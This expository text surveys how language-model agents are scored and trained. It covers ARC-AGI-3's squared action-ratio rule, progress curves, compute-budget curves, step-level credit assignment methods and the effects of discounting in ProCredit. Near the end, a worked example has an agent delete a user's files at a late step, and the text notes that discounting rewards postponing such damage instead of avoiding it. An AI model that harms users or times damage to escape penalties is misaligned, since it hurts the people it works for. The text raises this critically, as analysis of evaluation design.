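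Only actions that affect the game count. The model can reason for as long as it likes between moves, much as a robot can turn for free under SPL. If people need h actions for a level and the agent needs a, its score for the level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

and an unfinished level scores 0. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.32, but the text gives the maximum as 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which tested agents with the official scoring program, gives the version above. The table compares it with the plain ratio that SPL uses.

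| Agent's actions compared with the reference | Plain ratio, as in SPL | ARC-AGI-3 level score |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 1 | 1.15 |
| The same | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 times | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 times | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Twice | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Five times | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Ten times | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The last row can't occur in official runs, which stop the agent at five times the human count. ARC Prize introduced this limit because the runs are expensive, and considers its effect on scores negligible. Being stopped can lower an agent's score on a level by at most 0.04.

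The reference h comes from people who had never seen the game. About ten members of the public try each game, and ARC Prize ranks those who finished a level by the number of actions they took. The median count is h for that level. If an even number of people finished, h is the higher of the two middle counts.

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 and the last for 1/3. ARC Prize gives later levels more weight because the early ones are easy and an agent may pass them by luck. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes the first four of five levels gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%.

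When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the baseline came from the second-best player instead of the median player, and no level could score more than 1. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the current rules to April 14. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains both changes. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and that choice could put the minimum number of actions out of reach, so a tight baseline partly rewarded luck. Under the cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100%, because good levels couldn't make up for the bad one. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

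### GPT-6 Astra's results

Every frontier model that ARC Prize tested at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 scored below 1%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

That score depended on the harness, the program that connects the model to the game. With the standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, Astra's best score was 62.7%. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With that harness and the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 98.6%. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

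An advantage that large adds little to the score, because the scoring rule caps it at 1.15, which an agent reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline. Without the cap, using 51.7% fewer would score about 4.3. The score can therefore show whether an agent has caught up with people, but it doesn't measure any lead beyond that 7%.

ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected action counts to keep separating people from AI even after models began to complete the games. If this pattern holds, counting completed levels would rank the strongest models in much the same order as a score that also counts actions. The action count still helps to identify brute force. In a 2025 preview contest, the top two entries both searched widely for winning moves and scored 12.58% and 6.71%.

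An agent that is efficient in actions can still be expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. Action counts are relevant to the argument that speed shows understanding, but they are a poor measure of cost when an agent can do most of its work between actions.

### The dispute over the rule

Critics object to the squaring because it punishes exploration so heavily. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human players keeps only a quarter of the credit. Some exploration is unavoidable in a game without instructions. The baseline partly allows for this because the human players had to explore too, but an agent that explores a little more than they did loses credit quickly.

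ARC Prize defends squaring by arguing that a plain ratio is too generous. An agent that took twice as many actions as a person would get half the credit, which makes it hard to tell a nearly human performance from a much worse one. With squaring, the score gap between an agent that matches people and one that takes 1.25 times as many actions grows from 0.20 to 0.36, but the gap between agents that take five and ten times as many shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03. Squaring therefore helps most when comparing agents close to human level, and no agent was close when the benchmark launched.

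Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to agent actions can also change which agent wins. Suppose two levels have equal weight and a baseline of 10 actions each. Agent A finishes them in 10 and 50 actions, and agent B takes 15 on both. With plain ratios, B is ahead by 0.67 to 0.60. With squared ratios, A is ahead by 0.52 to 0.44, although it took twice as many actions in total. A researcher looking for isolated cases of human-level learning might prefer A, but most people paying for the actions would prefer B.

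A more serious problem is that the score mixes completion with speed. In a five-level game, an agent that matches the baseline on the first four levels but never finishes the last scores 66.7%, while one that finishes all five with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%. Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness could in principle come from finishing every level with 26% more actions than people, or from failing many of the hardest levels. Publishing the share of levels completed would distinguish these cases. *VISTA* also reports the total number of actions because runs with equal scores can differ in efficiency.

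The human baseline is also easy to misread. The Decoder cautioned in its launch report that human and machine scores aren't on the same scale. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. Its figures for the 25 public games show that players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The baseline leaves out anyone who got stuck on a level, so a score of 100% means playing as efficiently as a typical person who succeeds, rather than a typical person overall.

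Counting only players who finished the level makes sense for measuring efficiency, because the action count of someone who gave up is weak evidence of how many actions the level needs. Using the median also reduces the influence of one lucky player. But the median can be based on very few people. Only two of twelve players finished the last level of the game sp80, so the baseline for that level is the slower player's action count.

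### Area under the progress curve

A score can reward early progress without any human reference. Ding, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *SkillGen*, used one to test a method that shows agents examples of useful actions. They plotted the share of subgoals completed after each step, using AgentBoard's subgoals, and measured the area under the progress curve (AUPC). With p_i as the progress after step i of a run of n steps,

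AUPC = (1/n) × sum over i of (p_(i−1) + p_i)/2

An agent that makes most of its progress early scores higher than one that makes it late. But the formula divides by the length of the agent's own run, so it doesn't reward speed as intended. An agent that progresses steadily from 0 to 1 scores 0.5 whether it takes five steps or fifty.

A failed run can even have a higher AUPC than a successful one. If an agent reaches 75% progress in three steps and then gets stuck until it hits the 20-step limit, its AUPC is 0.69. An agent that progresses steadily and finishes the task in five steps gets only 0.5. Ding and colleagues report a milder case with a 7B model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. Their full method succeeded 55.2% of the time and had an AUPC of 0.464. Without the retrieved examples, it succeeded only 50.7% of the time but had a slightly higher AUPC of 0.471.

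The remedy is to divide every run's total by the same step limit and, if an agent finishes early, to count its final progress at each remaining step. The agent that finishes in five steps then scores 0.875, and the stuck agent still scores 0.69.

With this correction, the measure is a discounted score. If progress jumps when the agent reaches a checkpoint, reaching one worth w at step t of a limit T adds w × (1 − t/T) to the score. This value falls linearly with t, whereas exponential discounting removes a constant percentage with each step. A checkpoint reached halfway through the allowed steps is worth half as much as one reached at the start, and one reached at the last permitted step is worth nothing. The evaluator therefore has to choose T carefully, because a longer limit reduces the penalty for each step of delay.

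### Discounts for readers who stop

Designers of search engines have long used discounted scores, with a clearer reason for the discount. A search engine returns a ranked list, and a good result far down the list is worth less because fewer people will read that far. Järvelin and Kekäläinen introduced the best-known measure, discounted cumulative gain (DCG), in the early 2000s. In its common form, with rel_i as the relevance of the result at rank i,

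DCG = rel_1/log₂(2) + rel_2/log₂(3) + rel_3/log₂(4) + …

The first result has full weight, the third has half and the fifteenth has a quarter. This logarithmic discount reduces the weights much more slowly than an exponential one would, so results far down the list still add to the score.

Järvelin and other colleagues extended the measure in 2008 to whole search sessions, in which a person tries several queries. Session DCG also divides the score of the q-th query's results by 1 + log_b(q), where b reflects the searcher's patience. With b = 4, results from the fourth query count half as much as they would from the first. A session is closer to an agent's situation than a single list is, since each new query takes effort.

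Rank-biased precision, which Moffat and Zobel proposed in the same year, makes the reader explicit. After each result, the reader goes on to the next with probability p and stops otherwise. If r_i is 1 for a relevant result and 0 for an irrelevant one, the score is

RBP = (1 − p) × (r_1 + p r_2 + p² r_3 + …)

With p = 0.8, the reader looks at five results on average, and the tenth has about 13% of the weight of the first. This weighting is the discounted return with p in place of γ, and as in Shapley's games, the discount reflects the chance of stopping at each step. But a search company can estimate p from records of how far its users read.

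The reasoning applies to agents only if someone is watching and may give up. For a chat assistant, records of abandoned sessions would show how often that happens. A programmer who leaves an agent to fix a bug overnight doesn't read its steps in order and benefits as much from a fix at step 60 as from one at step 10, so p is practically 1 and there is no reason to discount the later fix.

### Performance as a curve over the budget

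Another approach is to report how performance changes with the amount of work the agent may do, rather than look for the right penalty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, recommends this in *More compute, more capability* (2026), arguing that an agent's ability is best understood as a curve of performance against computing budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the reported score is a lower bound on the agent's ability.

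Its researchers, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, drew such curves for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They measured the budget in tokens instead of steps, which also counts the reasoning between actions. The agent worked on each task with a very large budget and could submit several answers. For each successful run, the team noted the number of tokens used by the first correct answer. The height of the curve at budget t is the share of runs that had succeeded by then:

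success(t) = (number of runs with a correct answer within t tokens) / (number of runs)

One long run therefore gives a result for every smaller budget. The table shows the average gain from extending four benchmarks beyond the largest budget published tests typically allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Extended budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
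| TerminalBench (terminal tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

On the two software benchmarks, nearly all the observed successes came within the usual budgets, but on the other two, the usual budgets cut off many runs that would have succeeded. The gains from larger budgets also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath average is imprecise because the set had only 12 tasks.

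A fixed limit is itself a harsh way of scoring speed, since it gives full credit to a success just before the limit and none to one just after. According to AISI, this affects the longest tasks most, because the computing an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. About 8% of its smaller cybersecurity tasks could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the strongest models could succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to 14 hours.

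These curves never fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the agent later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. This makes the agents look better than they are. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. A user who can't check the answers would probably see success rates closer to these lower ones.

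A curve is also harder to use than a single number. Two agents' curves may cross, with one agent better on a small budget and the other on a large one, so the choice depends on how much the user can spend. Long runs are also expensive. AISI itself kept a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens in its regular tracking of progress on cybersecurity tasks, although it knew this understated what the models could do. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons.

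An evaluator who needs a single budget can choose the one with the lowest cost per success. AISI found that this cost first falls as the budget grows, because very short runs rarely succeed, and later rises as more of the money goes to runs that will fail anyway.

An evaluator who needs a single score can instead average the curve over the budgets that users have. A success at step t then counts in proportion to the share of users who would still be waiting, so each step penalty implies a claim about users' patience that can be checked. The corrected AUPC fits users whose patience is spread evenly between zero and the limit, and an exponential discount fits users who give up at a constant rate. ARC-AGI-3's squared ratio would fit a group in which three-quarters give up before the agent has taken twice as many actions as a person. ARC Prize offers the rule as a measure of learning, but anyone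 who uses it to compare working agents would be assuming that their users' patience follows this pattern.

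## Estimating what each step contributed

Instead of assuming that credit fades with distance, a designer can credit each step with the change it made to the agent's chance of success. Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time from the position before a step and 70% of the time from the position after it. The step earns 0.4, whether it is the second step of the attempt or the fiftieth. If V is the value of a state, here the chance of success from it, the credit for step t is

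c_t = V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

A step that leaves the chance of success unchanged earns 0, and one that lowers it earns a negative reward. This reward is the temporal-difference error with γ = 1 and no reward before the end of the task, so the designer does not have to choose a decay rate.

The rule gives different credit to opening the right file at step 2 and opening the wrong one, which backward decay treated alike. If the chance of success is 0.40 before the step, and becomes 0.65 after opening the right file or 0.35 after opening the wrong one, the credits are +0.25 and −0.05. The rule also means nobody has to decide how many points a checkpoint deserves, because reproducing the bug gets credit equal to the increase in the chance of repairing it.

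Like the changes in value in the bug repair, the credits add up to the final result minus the starting chance of success. If an attempt starts at 0.40 and fails, its steps' credits therefore total −0.40, however many steps there are.

Nobody can observe an agent's chance of success directly, so researchers estimate it from human judgments, from repeated attempts to finish the task, or with a model trained on final results. They use the estimates mainly to train agents and to choose between possible actions while an agent works. An evaluator can also use them to find where an attempt went wrong.

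### Labels from people

A process reward model is trained to score intermediate steps. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained early examples on solutions to mathematics problems in which people had marked the individual steps. The 2023 data set covers about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions.

Agents' steps are harder to label because their effects depend on an environment that the labeler may not fully see. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts at question answering, web research, tool use and customer service. A step got +1 if it was correct and helped, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. Two experts labeled each attempt and agreed on 89.1% of steps. All the experts had a computer science degree and at least a year's experience with language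 models. They could consult official solutions and labels suggested by three models. A separate group relabeled 100 attempts without the suggestions and matched the original labels 84% of the time.

These labels don't measure changes in the chance of success. Reading the bug report and finding the faulty function could both earn +1, although the first is routine and the second may decide the outcome. Fan and colleagues also give −1 to a mistake and to every later step that depends on it, until the agent corrects it. If an agent opens the wrong file and makes five edits to it, all six steps get −1. Scoring each step by the change in the chance of success would instead put most of the penalty on opening the file and give the edits close to 0, unless they made recovery harder.

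The labels for individual steps show how much information a single outcome score leaves out. On BFCL, a test of tool use, 64.3% of the steps in failed attempts were correct. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, 14.0% of the steps in successful attempts were wrong.

### Continuing many times from the same step

A program can estimate the chance of success after a step by letting an agent finish the task from there several times. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, average the outcomes. If R_1 to R_N are the final rewards of N continuations after step t, the estimate is

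v_t = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N

For the last step, the estimate is the attempt's own result. The formula gives the value after a step, so the step's credit is v_t − v_(t−1). If two of five continuations started before a step succeed, and four of five started after it do, the step's credit is 0.4.

With so few continuations, the estimate is very noisy. For a step that truly raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.7, five continuations from each position give a difference of 0.4 on average, but with a standard error of about 0.29. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 168 continuations from each position.

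The computation required also grows roughly with the square of the attempt's length. If every continuation ends at the same step number as the original attempt, running five continuations after each step adds 225 steps to a ten-step attempt. For a 200-step attempt, it adds about 99,500 steps, nearly 500 times as many as in the original attempt.

The program must also be able to return to the same position each time. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, stresses that giving the model the same text again doesn't restore the environment. In the bug repair, the files and running programs have to go back to their earlier state. This is easy with a disposable copy of a project, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent to a customer.

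Xiong and colleagues used N = 5 to train agents on short shopping, database and housework tasks. At each step of a successful attempt by GPT-4, they had their own agent choose an action, then compared the estimates for the two actions. If the agent's action scored lower by more than a set margin and its attempt also ended worse, they trained the agent to prefer GPT-4's actions from that point on.

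With this training, a small model, Llama-2-7B, reached an average reward of 69.4 out of 100. It reached 66.4 when the training compared only whole attempts, and 60.6 when it just imitated GPT-4. The gain from 66.4 to 69.4 is modest, and both of those scores come from the best of several rounds of training. In another experiment, which used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, average reward was 42.0 with outcome rewards and 64.8 with the step estimates. Most of that gap came from household tasks, where outcome-only training did very badly.

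### Models trained on final outcomes

A model trained on complete attempts with known outcomes can replace most of the continuations. It predicts the chance of success from the record of an attempt up to a given step.

In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) train such a model to predict the chance of success after an action, which they call promise, and how much that chance changed since the previous action, which they call progress. Progress is the credit c_t. In their example, an agent must log in before posting a comment. Opening the login page takes it away from the page with the comment box, but a good estimate of the chance of success shouldn't fall, because logging in is necessary.

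AgentPRM's training targets are calculated from the temporal-difference errors of recorded attempts. An error k steps later is weighted by (γλ)^k, as in eligibility traces, with λ set to 0.95, so AgentPRM still contains a hand-set decay. The decay isn't applied to the credit itself, but with limited data it may influence the predictions used to calculate the credit.

AgentPRM also assumes that an action always has the same result from the same state. When results vary, a change in predicted success reflects both the quality of the action and luck, as when the agent in the bug repair reran the tests and one failed.

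Xi and colleagues used the reward model mainly to guide agents at run time. In their largest search, the agent kept eight partial attempts, considered eight next actions for each, and retained the eight results that the reward model scored highest. On 100 WebShop tasks, a 3B model succeeded 76.0% of the time with AgentPRM, compared with 54.5% with a reward model trained on promise alone and 57.0% with one that scored only outcomes. An agent trained on its own successes succeeded 48.0% of the time without search. The gain from 48.0% to 76.0% therefore reflects much more computing at run time, as well as the credit estimates.

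The team also compared AgentPRM with a model trained on repeated continuations. That model used 1.9 times as many sampled tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks, and performed slightly worse on both. But this version marked an action 1 if any of 16 continuations succeeded, and 0 otherwise. From a position with a 30% chance of success, at least one of 16 will succeed 99.7% of the time. If a step raised the chance from 30% to 70%, the positions before and after it would both almost always be marked 1, so the step would earn nothing. The comparison is good evidence against this crude rule, but not against averaging the continuations as Xiong and colleagues did. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) presents a different method, also called AgentPRM, that does rely on repeated continuations.

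iStar avoids predicting the chance of success at all. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, train a second language model alongside the agent. After each batch of attempts, a program or another model ranks the attempts by outcome and forms pairs of better and worse ones. The second model learns to make the actions in the better attempts more probable relative to those in the worse ones. The reward for action a_t is

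r_t = β × log(p_new(a_t) / p_old(a_t))

where p_new is the probability the second model gives the action, p_old is the probability under the previous version of the agent, and β sets the scale. With β = 1, an action whose probability is 0.30 under the second model and 0.20 under the old agent earns about 0.41. If its probability falls from 0.20 to 0.10, it earns −0.69. The training program standardizes these rewards and adds them to the advantage of the whole attempt.

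Rewards on this scale don't measure changes in the chance of success, so the 0.41 here is unrelated to the 0.4 for a step that raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.7. Each comparison covers only the totals for two complete attempts. How the second model divides a total among the steps depends on what it has learned from many comparisons.

iStar needs no step labels or extra attempts, and no state has to recur, as GiGPO requires. It also works when only a judge's opinion of the result is available. In role-played conversations, it raised goal completion by up to 14% when the agent talked to itself and 48% when it talked to GPT-4o. The price is the memory and computing needed to keep updating a second language model throughout training.

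Two newer methods try to avoid that work. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* compares the probabilities from a model already trained by reinforcement learning with those from a reference model, so nobody has to train a reward model. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent summarizes a long attempt and cites the turns it considers critical. The training program then compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts to adjust their credit.

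### Testing the estimates directly

Researchers usually test a step-scoring method by training an agent with it and measuring how well the agent performs. This takes a lot of compute, and a good result may come from the training setup instead of the scores. *QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler et al., 2026) tests the scores without training an agent. It checks whether a method ranks actions in the same order as a strong reference agent's action values, which are the returns that agent can expect after each action.

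Suppose that, after opening the wrong file, the reference agent would succeed 60% of the time if it searched for the error message next, 45% if it opened another file, and 20% if it edited the wrong file. A method that scores these actions 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 ranks them correctly. The test doesn't penalize the method for misjudging the size of the gaps between them, although those errors would matter if a training program used the scores as rewards.

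The team compared 21 methods in four environments with six open models, running more than 1,200 experiments. Prompting a language model to rate actions consistently beat recent, more elaborate methods, and methods of the same type tended to perform alike. The result held across model sizes and environments. *SignalBench* reports the same finding with the same numbers of methods and models, but it appears to be an earlier version of the study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

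QVal is a good reason to try a simple prompt before building anything more complicated. But it ranks the methods against one another, so the best of them may still be poor. A better ordering won't necessarily produce a better agent, since training also depends on the size and noise of the rewards.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 prompted language-model judges with human experts on 1,302 attempts by web agents from five benchmarks. The experts reviewed each attempt for success, side effects and repetition. No judge was best on every benchmark. The best overall had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the attempts it passed had failed. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but identified only 55.9% of the successes.

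These judges rated whole attempts, and most used models from 2024 and early 2025. But rating a step by its effect on success is probably no easier than recognizing whether a finished attempt succeeded. In *AgentProcessBench*, models that judged final outcomes well also tended to judge steps well, with a correlation of 0.81 across 20 models.

Fan and colleagues directly tested how well models judge single steps. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. Based on the benchmark's label counts, a judge that called every step correct would match somewhat over 60%, and several smaller models did worse. Even the best models leaned toward positive labels and had trouble telling harmless exploration from mistakes. That distinction is hard to make because whether a search was useful often depends on what the agent later does with the results.

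The judges were worse at finding where an attempt first went wrong. Gemini 3 Flash identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of attempts. This is a serious problem for credit assignment because the first error is often the step that lowered the chance of success. A judge that misses it and marks down later steps instead will discourage the wrong actions.

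Step judgments can still add information. Fan and colleagues had models choose the best of eight attempts at web research questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning chose correctly 56.6% of the time when it judged only outcomes and 64.2% when it also used its step labels. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 56.6% to 58.5%. Judging by these percentages, the set probably had 53 tasks, so the gains come to four tasks for DeepSeek and one for Gemini.

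Averaging step labels is a poor way to compare agents. The smallest agent in the study, Qwen3-4B, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. On difficult tasks it tended to give up early, before it could make many mistakes.

### Who continues from the step

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to a particular agent, because agents differ in how well they recover from bad steps and make use of good ones. The table uses invented numbers to show how much finding the faulty function could be worth, depending on which agent makes the repair.

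| Agent that continues | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The weak agent can't write the repair even after finding the function, and the strong agent would have found the function anyway, so the step makes much difference only for the average agent. All three credits are correct, but each measures the value of the step when a different agent continues from it. Zhang therefore treats estimates based on different continuing agents as different quantities, not as better or worse measurements of the same one.

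*Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024) describes a model that scores an agent's actions. It was trained on attempts by a small agent, Phi-3-mini, and its scores doubled that agent's performance on WebShop. The scores also helped other agents, but less. The paper attributes the smaller gains to those agents reaching states and choosing actions unlike those in the training data.

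During training, the natural agent to use for continuations is the one being trained, because the estimates should show which actions help that agent. But the agent keeps changing, so old estimates become outdated. Xiong and colleagues used a fixed early version of their agent for all continuations. This is simpler, but in later rounds actions received credit for how much they would have helped a weaker agent. QVal uses a strong reference agent, so it may rate a difficult shortcut highly even if the agent being trained would fail to complete it.

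If each agent continues from its own steps to estimate their credit, the total credit can't be used to rank agents because it averages 0 for all of them. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time earns a total of 0.7 on each success and −0.3 on each failure, while an agent that succeeds 90% of the time earns 0.1 and −0.9. If the same reference agent continues from every agent's steps instead, the average total is the agent's success rate minus a constant, which gives the same ranking as outcome scoring. Two agents that always fail still tie, though a checkpoint score might separate them.

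The credits are more useful for diagnosis, which doesn't require adding them up. If one agent usually lowers the chance of success under a common reference agent sharply when it edits files, and another does so when it chooses search terms, their developers know what to work on.

### How far to trust published comparisons

Nearly every paper that introduces a credit-assignment method reports that the method beats earlier ones. Zhang collected 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 and checked how 42 of them reported their experiments. For basic comparisons, 40 tested their method against one that gives a whole attempt a single score, and 39 tested it without the new form of credit.

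The conditions of comparison were less reliable. Only 19 of the 42 papers fully matched the model, data and computing budget between their method and the alternatives. Twenty-one gave no measure of uncertainty, and only ten repeated the training, which is the best way to tell whether a gain would hold with another random start. Twenty-one reported in numbers the extra resources their method needed. The papers weren't a random sample, so these shares may not hold for the whole field.

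Zhang therefore declines to rank methods across papers. A gain within one study is evidence that a method helped with that model on those tasks, especially if the budgets matched and the team repeated the training. Scores of 76% for one method and 70% for another are almost no evidence of which is better if they come from different papers. Summaries are also worth checking against the original papers. Zhang's survey describes AgentPRM as eight times more efficient than training on repeated continuations, but Xi and colleagues reported that figure for a comparison with other reward models at run time. When they compared AgentPRM with continuations, they found savings of 1.5 to 2.8 times. The survey also lists iStar as needing no additional model, although iStar trains one.

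Better statistics can't always determine from logs how much each step contributed. Suppose every recorded attempt succeeded, whether the agent used tool A or tool B. The tools would look equally good. But if the agent tended to use each tool in situations that suited it, and the log doesn't record those situations, one tool may be much better overall. Zhang proves that in such cases it may be impossible to tell from the log even whether choosing A over B helps or hurts. Running both choices from the same restored state would settle the question, but this is hardest to do in long tasks with lasting side effects.

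No one has established when step-level estimates are worth the extra computation. With a fixed amount of computation, a designer can run many attempts and score only the results, or run fewer and estimate what each step contributed. Zhang expects the second option to become better as tasks get longer, but found no paper that had tested this systematically.

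## Whether discounting puts the wrong agent ahead

Discounting the points an agent earns at checkpoints is a simple way to combine progress and speed in one number, but it can rank an agent that fails above one that succeeds. The worked cases here are about evaluation, while the experiments and most of the theory are about training, where the discount factor affects what the agent learns to do.

### Two early checks against three late ones

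Suppose the bug repair has three checks of equal weight, and an agent that passes a check at step t earns γ^t/3. Agent A passes two checks, at steps 2 and 4, and then gets stuck. Agent B passes all three, at steps 10, 20 and 30. With γ = 0.95, A scores (0.95² + 0.95⁴)/3 = 0.57, and B scores (0.95¹⁰ + 0.95²⁰ + 0.95³⁰)/3 = 0.39.

| γ | Agent A (fails) | Agent B (succeeds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
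| 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 0.975 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The agents' order flips near γ = 0.975, so the choice between 0.99 and 0.95 determines which agent scores higher. At 0.95, if B's checks stay evenly spaced, B has to finish by about step 17 to beat an agent that never finishes.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a step. If B sends three commands per step, it passes its checks at steps 4, 7 and 10 and scores 0.70. That puts B back ahead of A, although B has done the same work as before.

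A's lead at a discount factor of 0.95 would be right for a user who has a 5% chance of leaving after each step and values every check for its own sake. A user who is just as likely to leave but only wants the repair is better off with B, because B has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of delivering it before the user leaves and A has none.

Without partial credit, an agent that always fails scores 0, but discounting can still rank a hasty agent above a reliable one. At γ = 0.95, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time at step 10 scores 0.24, while one that succeeds 90% of the time at step 30 scores 0.19.

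Reserving half of the credit for full completion, as TheAgentCompany does, puts B ahead by 0.70 to 0.29 at γ = 0.95 if the evaluator does not discount the completion bonus. If the evaluator does discount it, B leads by only 0.30 to 0.29.

### Long tasks and late damage

The problem grows with the length of the task. An average run on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench takes about 239 turns. A reward at step 239 keeps 9% of its weight at γ = 0.99 and about 0.0005% at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.95, an agent would get more credit for passing a check worth 0.001% of the total at step 1 than for earning all the rest at step 239.

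An evaluator could choose a discount factor to suit the length of the task. A reward at step 239 keeps half its weight if γ is about 0.997. But that factor takes only 3% off a reward at step 10, so it hardly distinguishes fast agents from slow ones on short tasks. If a benchmark mixes lengths, discounting also gives short tasks more weight. At γ = 0.99, finishing a ten-step task earns 0.90 and finishing a 239-step task earns 0.09, so one short task counts as much as ten long ones.

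Discounting shrinks penalties in the same way. Suppose an agent passes two checks worth half a point each, at steps 20 and 40, and then deletes the user's files at step 200, for a penalty of 1. A second agent passes only the check at step 20 and does no damage. Without discounting, the destructive agent scores 0 and the harmless one 0.5. At γ = 0.99, the penalty shrinks to 0.13, and the destructive agent scores 0.61 to the harmless one's 0.41.

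Late damage is as bad as early damage for the person who suffers it, and may be worse because there is more finished work to lose. In training, the same discounting gives an agent a reason to postpone damage instead of avoiding it, since a penalty of 1 counts for 0.82 at step 20 and 0.13 at step 200. An evaluator can avoid the problem by leaving penalties undiscounted or by setting the whole score to 0 after serious harm.

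### How ProCredit rewards progress

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) tested discounting directly in the training of language-model agents, using AppWorld, a simulated set of applications that an agent operates through tool calls. In one task, the agent must move a wake-up alarm to 6:00 and disable two other alarms, named Gym and Work. Three automatic checks decide whether it succeeded.

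ProCredit, their training method, reruns these acceptance checks after every turn. If Φ_t is the share of checks that pass after turn t, the turn earns

r_t = c × (Φ_t − Φ_(t−1))

with c set to 0.5. Reading the list of alarms earns 0, disabling Gym earns 0.17, and turning Gym back on would cost 0.17. The return from a turn is the sum of these rewards from that turn onward, plus an outcome reward of 1 if every check passes at the end. The table gives the returns for a successful attempt with and without discounting.

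| Turn | Action | Progress reward | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the alarm list | 0 | 1.50 | 1.27 |
| 2 | Moves the wake-up alarm | 0.17 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 3 | Disables Gym | 0.17 | 1.33 | 1.23 |
| 4 | Disables Work | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| 5 | Declares the task complete | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ProCredit calculates each turn's advantage as its return minus the average return over all turns in all attempts at the task. It adds this to a GRPO advantage for the whole attempt, calculated from the outcome and the final progress. Without discounting, the credit for two neighboring turns differs by exactly the earlier turn's progress reward.

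The team trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on 90 tasks, three times each, and tested them on 168 others. Models trained with undiscounted ProCredit completed 4 to 5 percentage points more tasks than those trained with GRPO. ProCredit's lead over the best method that used only outcome rewards was 4.1 points for the smallest model but 0.2 for the largest. On a second test set of 417 tasks, some with applications that the agents had never used, ProCredit again came first at every size.

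Part of the gain comes from groups that GRPO can't use because every attempt fails. The attempts differed in progress in 55% of these groups for the smallest model and 39% for the middle one. Adding final progress to the score of the whole attempt didn't reliably improve on GRPO, so it also matters which turn gets the credit.

### What the discount cost

Ma, Zhu and colleagues then trained the same agents with γ = 0.95. The table shows the share of the 168 test tasks that each agent completed.

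| Training method | 4B model | 9B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| ProCredit, γ = 1 | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | 68.5% | 68.2% | 65.1% |

Removing the discount raised ProCredit's score by about 3 points on the smallest model and by about 10 and 13 points on the two larger ones. With the discount, ProCredit did worse than plain GRPO on the two larger models. Results varied a lot between training runs, especially with discounting, so the 3-point gain could be chance. The larger gains are more convincing because GiGPO, given the same progress rewards, also improved by 5.5 and 17.4 points on the two larger models without discounting.

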